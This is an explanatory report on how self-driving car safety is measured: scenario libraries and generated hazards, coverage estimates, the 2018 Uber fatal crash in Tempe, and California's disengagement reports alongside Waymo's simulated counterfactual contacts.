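All the changes are improvements, including those in common driving, where a policy trained on emergencies might have got worse. The size of the effect is less certain. A 45.5% fall in collisions could be luck if the count went from 11 to 6, but not if it went from 110 to 60.

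The road test in Shanghai consisted of three runs, two by day on a route of fast roads and one at night on town streets. The base policy's one disengagement came when a vehicle in the next lane began to merge without noticing the car. The base policy did not react and even tried to accelerate, so the other driver had to abandon the lane change. The post-trained policy slowed down early in a similar encounter. The researchers wanted this kind of improvement, but the difference in disengagements could be luck.

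World Engine can rebuild only the kinds of event that someone has recorded. Its images also deteriorate when the car strays far from the recorded route, and its pedestrians and cyclists are less realistic than its vehicles. Repeated rounds of post-training destabilised the smaller policy, so the published results come from a single round.

Recorded clips can also be poor starting points for dangerous scenarios. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, found that in 20.44% of the clips in a widely used Waymo dataset the recording car never moves, and in 30.39% no other road user is within 10 metres at the start. Changing how other road users drive does little to make such clips dangerous. The researchers' generator instead learns where to add a road user and where to send it, and they retrain it for each driving policy because policies fail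 in different ways.

### OnCue: fewer collisions, slower driving

*OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) measures how training on generated hazards affects a car's behaviour when no hazard is present. It adds hidden hazards to recorded traffic, such as a cyclist who emerges from behind a queue, and controls when each hazard becomes visible and when it would reach the car's path. It then searches 1,316 possible manoeuvres to determine whether the car could still avoid a collision once the hazard is visible. The safe manoeuvres become training demonstrations.

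Ma and colleagues retrained LatentDriver, a published driving policy, on a half-and-half mix of demonstrations and ordinary recordings. For comparison, they retrained it on recordings alone:

| Measure | Before retraining | Recordings only | Recordings and OnCue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collided with the hazard | 73.3% | 78.4% | 23.7% |
| Responded safely | 8.1% | 6.5% | 37.8% |
| Arrived late or never set off the hazard | 0.2% | 11.1% | 28.6% |
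| Distance in 8 seconds with the hazard removed | 103.1 m | 71.1 m | 58.4 m |

The first three measures come from scenes in which a safe response was possible. Some hazards start moving only when the car reaches a certain position and speed, and others move on a fixed schedule. A car that crawls or stops may never trigger the first kind and may arrive late for the second. The share of such runs rose from 11.1% to 28.6% with OnCue's demonstrations, and the car covered 18% less distance in scenes with the hazard removed.

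The car learned to avoid hazards as well as to drive more slowly. Ma and colleagues selected about 115 scenes in which, with the hazard removed, the OnCue-trained car went at least as far as the comparison car. In these scenes, collisions still fell from 77.1% to 42.0%. The drop is smaller than in the full set, which suggests that slower driving accounts for part of the overall gain. Excluding training examples in which the car stood still did not restore the lost distance.

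Passengers would notice this trade-off, and it could mislead anyone who judges the car by its takeover rate. If a car hesitates on clear roads, people may take over more often for comfort even though they need to do so less often to avoid danger.

OnCue also shows how a surrogate can be a poor guide to which scenarios are difficult. When Ma and colleagues gave the rule-based planner PDM-Closed more time between seeing a cyclist and the potential collision, its collision rate fell from 59.1% to 5.5%. LatentDriver collided more often with the longer warning. In 29 situations it avoided a cyclist who appeared one second ahead but hit one who appeared three seconds ahead, apparently because it got past before the cyclist with the shorter warning arrived. A library ranked by PDM-Closed's crashes would give too little weight to the scenarios in which LatentDriver was most dangerous.

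### How much is missing from a library?

No library contains everything a car will meet, but its builders can estimate how much is missing. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the number of scenario types that have appeared exactly once. If $N_1$ types have appeared once in $n$ encounters, the chance that the next encounter is of a new type is about

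$$\frac{N_1}{n}$$

To see why, suppose each encounter has probability $p_i$ of being type $i$. After $n$ encounters, the chance that the next one is of an unseen type is, on average, $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$. The expected number of types seen exactly once is $\sum_i n\,p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, and dividing this by $n$ gives almost the same sum.

Suppose a fleet logs 10,000 encounters, and 20 types of encounter appear only once. About one in 500 further encounters will then be of a new type. If the fleet has one encounter per kilometre, it will meet a new type about every 500 km. With 100 million encounters logged and 1,000 types seen once, the average distance between new types rises to about 100,000 km. If the car crashes in 1% of encounters of a new type, these alone would cause a crash about every 10 million km.

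The estimate can be made without knowing how many types exist, but it assumes that the next encounter comes from the same mixture of roads, weather and traffic as the earlier ones. A library built in Phoenix therefore gives no such estimate for London. The estimate covers how often new types occur, not how dangerous they are.

Hauer and colleagues (2019) approached the question through the coupon collector's problem: how many packets must someone buy to collect a complete set of cards? In driving, the cards are scenario types and the packets are encounters. If there are $k$ equally common types, the average number of encounters needed to see them all is

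$$k\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

For 100 types this is about 519. The last few types take most of the time, because by then almost every encounter is a repeat. Real types are far from equally common, so the total depends mainly on the rarest ones. It takes about three million encounters to have a 95% chance of seeing a type that occurs once in a million. If a hundred types are that rare, it takes about 7.6 million to have the same chance of seeing them all. The calculation therefore depends on an assumption about how often the rarest types occur, and nobody has good figures for that.

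### What counts as a type?

Both calculations depend on how narrowly each type is defined. If every type in the coupon example splits into ten equally common ones, there are 1,000 types and the average rises from 519 encounters to about 7,500. If the definition includes the gap between vehicles to the nearest centimetre, nearly every encounter is unique and the Good–Turing estimate approaches 100%.

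Real crash records show the same dependence. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, started with 1,911 American reports of crashes involving automated cars. They kept only those in which both parties were going straight, turning left or turning right, since their simulator could easily reproduce these movements. That left 235 crashes, which fall into nine combinations:

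| Other party | Automated car straight | Turning left | Turning right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 120 | 26 | 16 |
| Turning left | 36 | 9 | 1 |
| Turning right | 9 | 4 | 14 |

Only one combination appears exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of seeing a new combination is 1 in 235, or 0.4%. The actual chance is zero, because these definitions allow only nine combinations and all nine have appeared. But 88% of the original reports fell outside those nine, so coverage of the same crashes can look complete or poor depending on the definition used.

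A useful definition would group situations in which the car behaves similarly, so that passing one test is evidence about the others. Such a definition is difficult to write for a neural network, because its failures may not follow the categories that people use. This difficulty also limits what generated variants can add. World Engine can turn one recorded cut-in into hundreds, which covers cut-ins more thoroughly but doesn't cover types of situation that no one has recorded.

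### Testing the known and searching for the unknown

ISO 34502, an international standard, also sets out a scenario-based framework for testing hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design falls short. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that this standard and similar ones concentrate on the vehicle's own functions, such as whether it perceives objects correctly. They make a two-part proposal for an independent body to test how a car behaves among other road users, without needing access to its software.

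The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving test. For each competency, such as coping with a cut-in, the examiners vary the settings of a scenario. They grade each cut-in by how hard the car must brake to avoid a collision. They leave out cases that need no response and cases in which no car could avoid a crash. The car must pass every remaining case in the sample.

A finite number of passes can't cover every possible gap and speed, so Liu and colleagues assume that a car which passes one case will probably pass similar ones. The assumption covers a smaller range of cases around a harder one, so testers need more hard cases. The method turns the passes into a confidence level for the whole competency. That confidence level depends on the assumption about similar cases, which the test itself does not establish. LatentDriver had trouble with cyclists who gave it *more* warning, which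 is a good reason to include easy cases as well as hard ones.

Liu and colleagues cite research in which over 90% of automated cars' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A library of only extreme events would miss most of these crashes, which is another reason to include ordinary situations.

The Driving Intelligence Test is designed to find failures that nobody thought to specify and to estimate the car's overall crash rate. It uses natural traffic with occasional dangerous manoeuvres and importance weights, as in dense RL. At each critical moment, it selects the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more probable, while the others drive normally.

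Liu and colleagues also try to make the traffic model's crashes realistic. Simulated drivers sometimes briefly overlook one of their six nearest neighbours, at error rates based on studies of what causes crashes. The researchers compare the mix of simulated crashes with real crash statistics, adjust each error rate by up to a factor of two, and repeat. This addresses the main weakness of the earlier work because it checks dangerous behaviour as well as everyday driving. But many combinations of errors could produce the same crash statistics, and those statistics mostly describe crashes between human drivers.

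### Scenarios or mileage?

Scenarios have strong practical advantages over road testing. Measuring a rare event on the road requires driving an enormous distance, and much of the evidence is out of date once the software changes. With scenarios, a developer can test two versions of the software overnight and see exactly where their results differ, and nobody gets hurt when the car fails.

Developers can train a car to pass a fixed list of tests, as Feng and colleagues noted in 2019. Drawing tests at random from a large library makes this harder. Unlike any library, real traffic contains every type of event at its true frequency, including types that nobody has named. Driving in real traffic also supplies the frequencies that importance sampling needs and the event types seen only once, which coverage estimates use.

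Supervised mileage is a weaker check, because after a takeover no one can see what the car would have done. In their dense RL paper, Feng and colleagues reported 1.9 crashes per million miles for human drivers and about 20 disengagements per million miles for the best automated cars in California's 2021 reports. They treated this as a sign that automated cars were much less safe, while acknowledging criticism of the disengagement figures. If one disengagement in ten would otherwise have ended in a crash, the automated cars would have crashed about as often as human drivers, but if it were one in a hundred, human drivers would have crashed nearly ten times as often as the automated cars. A simulated test can continue past the point where a supervisor would have taken over, so it can count crashes directly, provided the simulated traffic behaves like real traffic.

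## Uber's fatal test crash in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a supervised Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with a self-driving car. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but neither the software nor the operator in the driver's seat braked for her.

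The car's planner followed rules and limits that engineers had set. It was not trained by reinforcement learning, so there is no reward function to audit. But an organisation can also optimise a metric, and Uber tracked both how far its cars drove between takeovers and how smooth the ride was.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's own data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

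| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
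| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. It predicted that a vehicle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object with no history of movement. The software also did not account for the possibility that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing that way.

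Because of the late recognition, the car needed emergency braking to stop. At the first detection, it was about 107 metres away and could have stopped by braking gently, at 1.8 metres per second squared. With 2.5 seconds left, it needed to slow at about 4.2 metres per second squared, and with 1.2 seconds left, at about 8.4.

### One second of waiting

Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared. It also limited jerk, the rate at which the deceleration could change, to 5 metres per second cubed. If avoiding a collision required more than either limit, the software treated the situation as an emergency:

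1. For one second, it suppressed hard braking and gave the operator no alert. Meanwhile it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over.
2. If the hazard remained and braking within the limits could still prevent a collision, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed.
3. If braking within the limits could not prevent a collision, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It did not brake hard just to reduce the speed of impact.

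In Tempe, the one-second wait began 1.2 seconds before impact, and the alert sounded with 0.2 seconds left. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Removing the wait alone would not have reduced the impact speed much. The car was about 22 metres away when the wait began. If it had started braking at once within Uber's limits, it would have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph, because the jerk limit made the braking build slowly. With the looser jerk limit that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. These estimates ignore any delay in the brakes.

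Uber told the NTSB that it suppressed braking because of false alarms, in which the car would brake or swerve violently for a hazard that did not exist. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off in autonomous mode because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its factory system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

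### What the NTSB blamed

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and she glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Her last glance down began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to prevent the crash.

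The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system as the probable cause. Uber contributed by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively, and doing too little to prevent *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully because it usually works. The NTSB attributed all three failures to Uber's poor safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

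The board found that the restrictions on emergency braking increased the risk of testing on public roads. It did not name pressure to reduce takeovers or smooth the ride as a cause.

### How well documented are the targets?

Uber tracked miles per takeover, miles per "critical" takeover to prevent harm, and miles per "bad experience", such as harsh braking, according to leaked figures from March 2017 reported in IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention*. Fortune (2017) reported one takeover every 0.8 miles and one critical takeover about every 200 miles. About one takeover in 250 was therefore critical, so Uber could have greatly improved its overall rate without preventing any dangerous mistakes.

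A year later, Uber had a target of 13 miles per takeover in Arizona and was struggling to meet it. Wakabayashi (2018) reported this in the New York Times article *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash*, based on 100 pages of company documents and two unnamed people. The target is fairly well documented, but the exact rate the cars achieved is not. Waymo's cars averaged nearly 5,600 miles per takeover in California in 2017. Lee (2018) cautioned that Arizona did not require companies to disclose such figures, so nobody could compare the two companies' cars in the same state.

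The evidence for a smoothness target comes from a November 2018 Business Insider investigation based on internal documents and seven current and former employees. A November 2017 product document set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a planned year-end demonstration. Managers also hoped to impress Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, with a ride around April 2018. Two days after the document went out, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's emergency manoeuvres. They later restored some of its ability to swerve, but not to brake hard.

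Some employees inferred that the wish for a smooth ride had influenced the decision. The timing fits, but the engineers gave a different reason in their email, which was that emergency manoeuvres were dangerous if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were inattentive. One engineer blamed poor communication, saying that teams did not know what others had disabled. The documents show that there was a target and that the engineers suppressed braking soon afterwards, but they do not show that the target led to the suppression.

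The role of pay is similarly uncertain. Former staff told Business Insider that bonuses for reaching milestones encouraged haste, while Uber replied that only a few people had received them. The operator had also earned a bonus, but the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* lists its criteria as professionalism, collaboration and initiative, not takeovers. However, Uber conceded in its safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". An operator who knows that managers want more miles per takeover may hesitate to take over, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

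### Why suppressing braking improves the numbers

Whatever the engineers' motive, suppressing braking can reduce both hard stops and takeovers while making the car more dangerous. Suppose the software detects 1,000 emergencies over some distance, and only 10 are real. If the car brakes hard every time, it makes 990 needless hard stops, and the operator takes over during many of them. If it instead waits one second before braking, and 950 of the false alarms clear in that time, it makes at most 50 hard stops and the operator has fewer reasons to take over. But the car also brakes a second later in the real emergencies.

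The ten real hazards remain, and the car has lost a second in each, or about 20 metres at the speed of the Tempe car. If the car can no longer stop in time for any of them, safety depends on the operator. An operator who catches a share $s$ of these hazards leaves, on average, $10(1-s)$ unhandled. That is 0.1 if the operator catches 99%, but 3.4 if the operator catches 66%, roughly the share of the time that the Tempe operator was not looking down. Neither the takeover rate nor the count of bad experiences includes $s$. A hazard that the operator misses even improves the takeover rate, because no takeover occurs.

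A takeover count also doesn't measure outcomes. In Tempe, the operator disengaged the system by turning the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, so the fatal crash would add one to a plain count, the same as a takeover for a missed turn.

The engineers' concern about false alarms was still reasonable. Uber's cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not attribute these rear-end crashes to hard braking, but unnecessary hard braking would make such crashes more likely. The board accepted that a brief delay may make sense in a system still under development, but it objected that Uber had also removed other protections, including the factory braking and a second person in the car.

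Until autumn 2017, one operator watched the road while another recorded events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2018) reported that some staff had raised safety concerns about the change. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the self-driving unit, sent an email urging a review of the programme and better training for operators, according to The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019). Miller later argued that miles per disengagement is a poor measure of safety and that companies inflate it.

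### Supervisors get worse as takeovers become rare

A person supervising a car that needs help every mile is constantly reminded to pay attention. At 5,600 miles per takeover and an average of 25 mph, a reminder comes about every 224 hours, or once in 28 eight-hour shifts. The NTSB cites research from aviation, air traffic control and industrial monitoring that found people detect failures less reliably when a system seldom fails.

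The Tempe crash is only partial evidence for this pattern. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of complacency. But even if Uber's cars were meeting their target, they needed a takeover about once per 11-mile loop. Frequent takeovers evidently did not keep this operator attentive, perhaps because few were urgent.

Even a supervisor who is watching the road may not intervene in time. If the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a stationary car, a supervisor who has watched the system brake correctly hundreds of times may see the car and still wait for the system to brake, until it is too late to stop. Zhu and colleagues raised the same possibility for people who supervise a policy in training.

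Ordinary driver assistance systems also require constant supervision, and the NTSB cited driver inattention and overreliance on these systems in two other crashes, in Florida in 2016 and California in January 2018.

This decline can cancel out an improvement in the software. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every $m$ miles and its supervisor catches a share $s$ of them. Then

$$\text{crashes per mile} = \frac{1-s}{m}, \qquad \text{takeovers per mile} = \frac{s}{m}$$

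where the second formula counts only takeovers for dangerous mistakes. With a mistake every 1,000 miles and a supervisor who catches 99.9% of them, the car crashes once per million miles. If the software improves to one mistake every 10,000 miles but the supervisor now catches only 99%, the car still crashes once per million miles, although its takeover rate has fallen by about 90%. The software really is ten times better in this example, and a driverless version would benefit fully, but it would still crash every 10,000 miles.

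### Can good supervision contain the risk?

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it drove only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. By then it had made several changes:

- **Prediction.** The software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere.
- **Braking.** Uber removed the one-second wait, raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed, and let the car brake hard even when it could only soften a collision. The Volvo's own emergency braking stayed on.
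- **Supervision.** Each car again carried two people. A camera triggered a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Shifts in that seat could last no more than four hours.
- **Organisation.** An independent safety department took over operator training and operational safety.

In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber also reported no increase in false hard braking, though its evidence came from driving at no more than 25 mph. Uber's safety report called for "tractable, credible" safety metrics, but the Eno Center for Transportation's *Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for "Tractable, Credible" Safety Metrics* (2018) noted that the report did not develop its own measurement framework.

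Brad Templeton argues in *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* that every prototype regularly makes dangerous mistakes, so the primary fault lay in how Uber chose and managed its safety drivers. The NTSB's evidence largely supports this. Uber had cameras facing its safety drivers but rarely reviewed the footage. When it did check, between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking the phone policy. Regular checks or a second person in the car might well have stopped the safety driver in Tempe from watching a show.

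Good supervision can therefore make testing much safer, even with immature software. It is less certain to help when a supervisor sees a hazard but waits for the car to respond, because a gaze-tracking camera cannot detect whether the supervisor expects the car to brake by itself.

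## California's disengagement reports

Unlike Arizona, California required companies that tested self-driving cars on its public roads to report their disengagements, or takeovers, from 2014 until 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published the reports every year, so outsiders could follow dozens of companies, although each company decided for itself which takeovers counted.

### What counted as a disengagement

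California's legislature allowed testing on public roads in 2012, and the DMV issued its first testing rules in 2014. Disengagements included detected failures and cases in which safe operation required the test driver to take "immediate manual control". In driverless test cars, they included deactivations needed for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for a hearing.

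*Mutual Benefit* (2024), a paper in favour of sharing more data with the public, points out that the rule did not define "safe operation" or say how soon "immediate" was. If a car drifted towards a cyclist and the test driver steered it away, the company had to decide whether safety had required the takeover, because the car might have corrected itself a moment later.

Even the California DMV described the reporting requirement inconsistently. When it explained why it was dropping the reports, it wrote that companies had been required to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, which is much broader than the definition.

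### From 26 miles to 60,000

In the reports for 2019, Waymo had 0.076 disengagements per 1,000 miles, or about one every 13,000 miles. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise had 0.082, or about one every 12,000 miles, and the ride-hailing company Lyft had 38.8, or about one every 26 miles.

The last full reporting year ran from December 2024 to November 2025. These figures come from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* (2026), a press release based on the DMV's data:

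| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 0.016 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 0.052 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 1.55 | 646 |

When the California DMV published the reports, it warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that it had not designed them for comparing companies. Five days later, Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, used the figures to argue that Nuro's technology was not ready for Uber's planned robotaxis.

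In the table, Zoox drove three times as far between disengagements as Waymo, a difference too large to be due to chance. But the table excludes Waymo's passenger trips in California, which already numbered more than a million a month.

### The miles that disappeared

Companies did not have to report disengagements on private roads, in other states, in simulation or in cars below SAE Level 3. They also did not have to report them for cars operating under a deployment permit, which a company needs to run a commercial driverless service. A company that made enough progress to deploy its cars therefore no longer had to report disengagements for much of its driving.

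Reported test mileage fell by about half in 2024. It was 9,068,861 in the year to November 2023, according to The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024), and 4,498,066 a year later, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). It fell partly because Waymo was moving its driving from testing to deployment, and partly because Cruise lost its driverless permits after a crash in October 2023 in which its car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. Test mileage rose above 9 million again in the final year, and nearly half of it was driverless.

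According to the State Assembly, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between the start of 2023 and September 2025. All companies combined reported about 23 million test miles over almost the same three years, so the reports must have left out well over half of Waymo's driving. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they had repeatedly entered construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Disengagement reports would not have covered such incidents in a deployed fleet.

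### What the reports were good for

The reports were public and mandatory, and they were most useful for tracking changes within one company. Nuro averaged 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 and 646 in 2025. At the 2024 rate, its 2025 mileage would have produced about 77 disengagements instead of 244, so chance can't explain the change. Possible causes include worse software, a new vehicle, harder roads and stricter reporting. The regulator can't identify the cause from the count alone, but has good reason to ask Nuro about it.

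The descriptions of individual failures could be more useful than the totals, and companies have little reason to publish them voluntarily. After the 2017 reports, the DMV asked eight companies for further details, which The Drive's *California Reports Highlight Autonomous Cars' Shortcomings* summarised. A Waymo car missed a sign forbidding right turns on red. Cruise's cars failed to give way to another vehicle and braked too gently for a stop sign. Baidu's cars misclassified traffic lights and recognised pedestrians late.

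### Roads, thresholds and delays

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that data collected for compliance can be accurate and still fail to show which system is safer. The frequency of disengagements depends on where a company drives and what it chooses to log, and a disengagement is not itself a measure of safety.

Driving on easier roads raises a car's average miles per takeover, even if its software stays the same. Suppose a car needs a takeover every 2,000 miles in the city and every 20,000 miles on freeways. If it does 80% of its driving in the city, it averages about 2,400 miles per takeover. If it does 80% on freeways, it averages about 7,100. A company's figures remain comparable from year to year if its routes stay the same, but companies that are making progress usually expand to new roads.

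Reporting thresholds may matter even more. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) counts every disengagement, whatever the reason, in 6.1 million miles of supervised driving around Phoenix in 2019. It reports that 27 would have led to contact with another road user and that more than 99.9% would not, which implies at least 27,000 disengagements, or an average of at least one every 226 miles. In California, under the narrower definition, Waymo reported one every 13,000 miles for the same year. The roads differed, but that is unlikely to account for most of a nearly 60-fold gap.

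A company that keeps the same threshold can still measure its own progress, but outsiders can't check whether the threshold has stayed the same.

Test drivers may also delay taking over. If the driver waits another second and the car resolves the problem on its own, the company has one fewer disengagement to report. This gives companies a motive to encourage waiting, but it isn't evidence that any did. Companies also had to report collisions, which discouraged delay somewhat, since waiting too long can cause a crash. But most delayed takeovers end harmlessly, so a company could benefit from the lower count for a long time before it had a crash.

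A driver's confidence affects the count even without such a motive. One study in the research review *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found that the number of system-initiated disengagements had fallen while the rate of manual ones stayed high. The study interpreted this as a lack of trust in the technology. If that is right, growing trust could lower the manual rate by itself, as it may have done among XPENG's customers.

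### From takeovers to crashes

The link between takeovers and safety can be written as an equation. Imagine that a car drives the same miles twice, once with a supervisor and once with nobody ready to take over. Every crash in the second drive belongs to one of two groups: either the supervisor would have prevented it by taking over, or it would have happened anyway. The crash rate without a human is therefore

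$$C_0 = q\,T + C_s$$

where $T$ is the number of takeovers per mile, $q$ is the share of takeovers that prevented a crash, and $C_s$ is the number of crashes per mile that happen despite the supervisor. The equation assumes that takeovers never cause crashes. If some do, those have to be subtracted, because the car would have avoided them on its own.

Suppose a car needs one takeover per 1,000 miles, 5% of takeovers prevent a crash, and four crashes per million miles happen despite supervision. The first row of this table shows that car, and the others show what happens after a single change. All figures except the share are per million miles:

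| | Takeovers | Takeovers that prevent a crash | Share $q$ | Crashes despite supervision | Crashes without a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original car | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 4 | 54 |
| Better comfort, so half of all takeovers disappear | 500 | 50 | 10% | 4 | 54 |
| Half of the dangerous mistakes fixed | 975 | 25 | 2.6% | 2 | 27 |
| Supervisor misses ten more dangerous mistakes | 990 | 40 | 4.0% | 14 | 54 |

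Fixing comfort problems halves the takeover rate but leaves the crash rate without a human unchanged, just like fixing navigation in the earlier example. Fixing half of the dangerous mistakes makes the car twice as safe on its own, but the takeover rate falls by only 2.5%, which a company could easily overlook. In the last row, the software is the same but the supervisor is less attentive, as Uber's was in Tempe. The takeover rate falls slightly, while the supervised car crashes more than three times as often.

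A takeover rate sets an upper limit on the rate of crashes that supervisors prevented, even if $q$ is unknown, because $q$ can't exceed 1. Waymo reported 174 disengagements in 2025, or 52 per million miles. If these include every takeover that prevented a crash, Waymo's supervisors prevented at most 52 crashes per million miles. This limit is too high to be of much use, because Feng and colleagues cited an estimate of 1.9 crashes per million miles for human drivers. The limit alone could show that a car is about as safe as a human driver only if takeovers were rarer than one per 500,000 miles and supervised crashes were also very rare. At any higher takeover rate, showing this requires an estimate of $q$.

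### Simulating the crash that did not happen

Schwall and colleagues, who worked at Waymo, simulated what the car would have done without each takeover to estimate how many takeovers had prevented a contact. Besides the 6.1 million supervised miles, their data include 65,000 driverless miles from January 2019 to September 2020. The cars drove on roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph, but not in heavy rain or dust storms.

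For each disengagement, Waymo took these steps:

1. It started a simulation from the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the disengagement, and let the driving software continue with the recorded sensor data.
2. It checked whether the simulated car overlapped at any point with the recorded positions of other road users.
3. If it did, Waymo replaced the other road user's recorded motion with a model of how a person brakes or swerves to avoid a collision.
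4. If the two still touched, Waymo estimated the severity from the speed and angle of impact.

The third step addresses a known weakness of log replay, which is that recorded vehicles don't react to the simulated car. In the paper's example, the car slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the operator takes over and speeds up again. In simulation without the takeover, the car keeps slowing, and the recorded vehicle behind drives through it.

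Waymo ran the software version that was on the car at the time of each event. The newest version would probably have produced better results, but partly because engineers had already used these events to improve it.

### Forty-seven contacts

Waymo's cars had 20 actual contacts, including one in driverless operation, and the simulations added 27 more. Two of the actual contacts happened after the operator had taken over and would have been somewhat worse without the takeover. Schwall and colleagues list these two by their simulated outcomes, for totals of 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

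The original counts fit the equation directly. In supervised driving, there were 19 actual contacts and 27 that the operators prevented:

| | Contacts | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Happened despite supervision ($C_s$) | 19 | 3.1 |
| Prevented by a takeover ($qT$) | 27 | 4.4 |
| Expected without a human ($C_0$) | 46 | 7.5 |

Without its operators, the fleet would have had a contact about every 133,000 miles instead of every 321,000 miles. The actual record therefore made the cars look more than twice as safe as they would have been alone. These rates are not comparable with rates of police-reported crashes because they include events such as a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car.

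Waymo expected no serious injuries from any of the 47 contacts. Eight of them, five simulated, were violent enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle. But 6.1 million miles is too short a distance to measure the rate of severe crashes. A fleet that averaged one every two million miles would have about a 5% chance of driving that far without any.

Schwall and colleagues stress that other road users broke a rule or made a mistake in nearly all the contacts, including the eight most serious. The car's behaviour is still relevant. In four simulated contacts, the car slowed for a right turn and another driver tried to pass it on the right. The other driver was at fault, but might not have tried to pass if it had been easier to tell that the car was about to turn.

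### How much depends on the other driver

One of the eight serious events was a simulated head-on collision with a vehicle travelling the wrong way at night. Waymo's car braked to a complete stop and the other vehicle hit it at 29 mph. Schwall and colleagues assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or exhausted and would not have swerved. A simulation with a more alert driver might have shown no collision.

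The same kind of assumption can also cause simulations to miss contacts. Waymo's published results use deterministic models, which give a single response to each situation. Suppose that in 100 disengagements, the driver behind would have stopped in time with a typical reaction, but three in every 100 drivers are looking away and would not stop. A model that uses only the typical reaction would show no contacts, although there would have been three on average. Schwall and colleagues mention using probabilities as a possible improvement and acknowledge that their simulations could be wrong in either direction.

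Waymo's method may undercount collisions because it used the model of human reactions only when the recorded and simulated paths overlapped. The model could therefore remove an apparent collision from the count but could not add one when the paths did not overlap.

Small errors of this kind matter because so many disengagements were classed as harmless. If one in a thousand of those 27,000 or more would really have ended in contact, the number of contacts that operators prevented would double. The 65,000 driverless miles are too few to test the estimate of 7.5 contacts per million miles. At that rate, Waymo should have expected about half a contact over that distance, and it had one.

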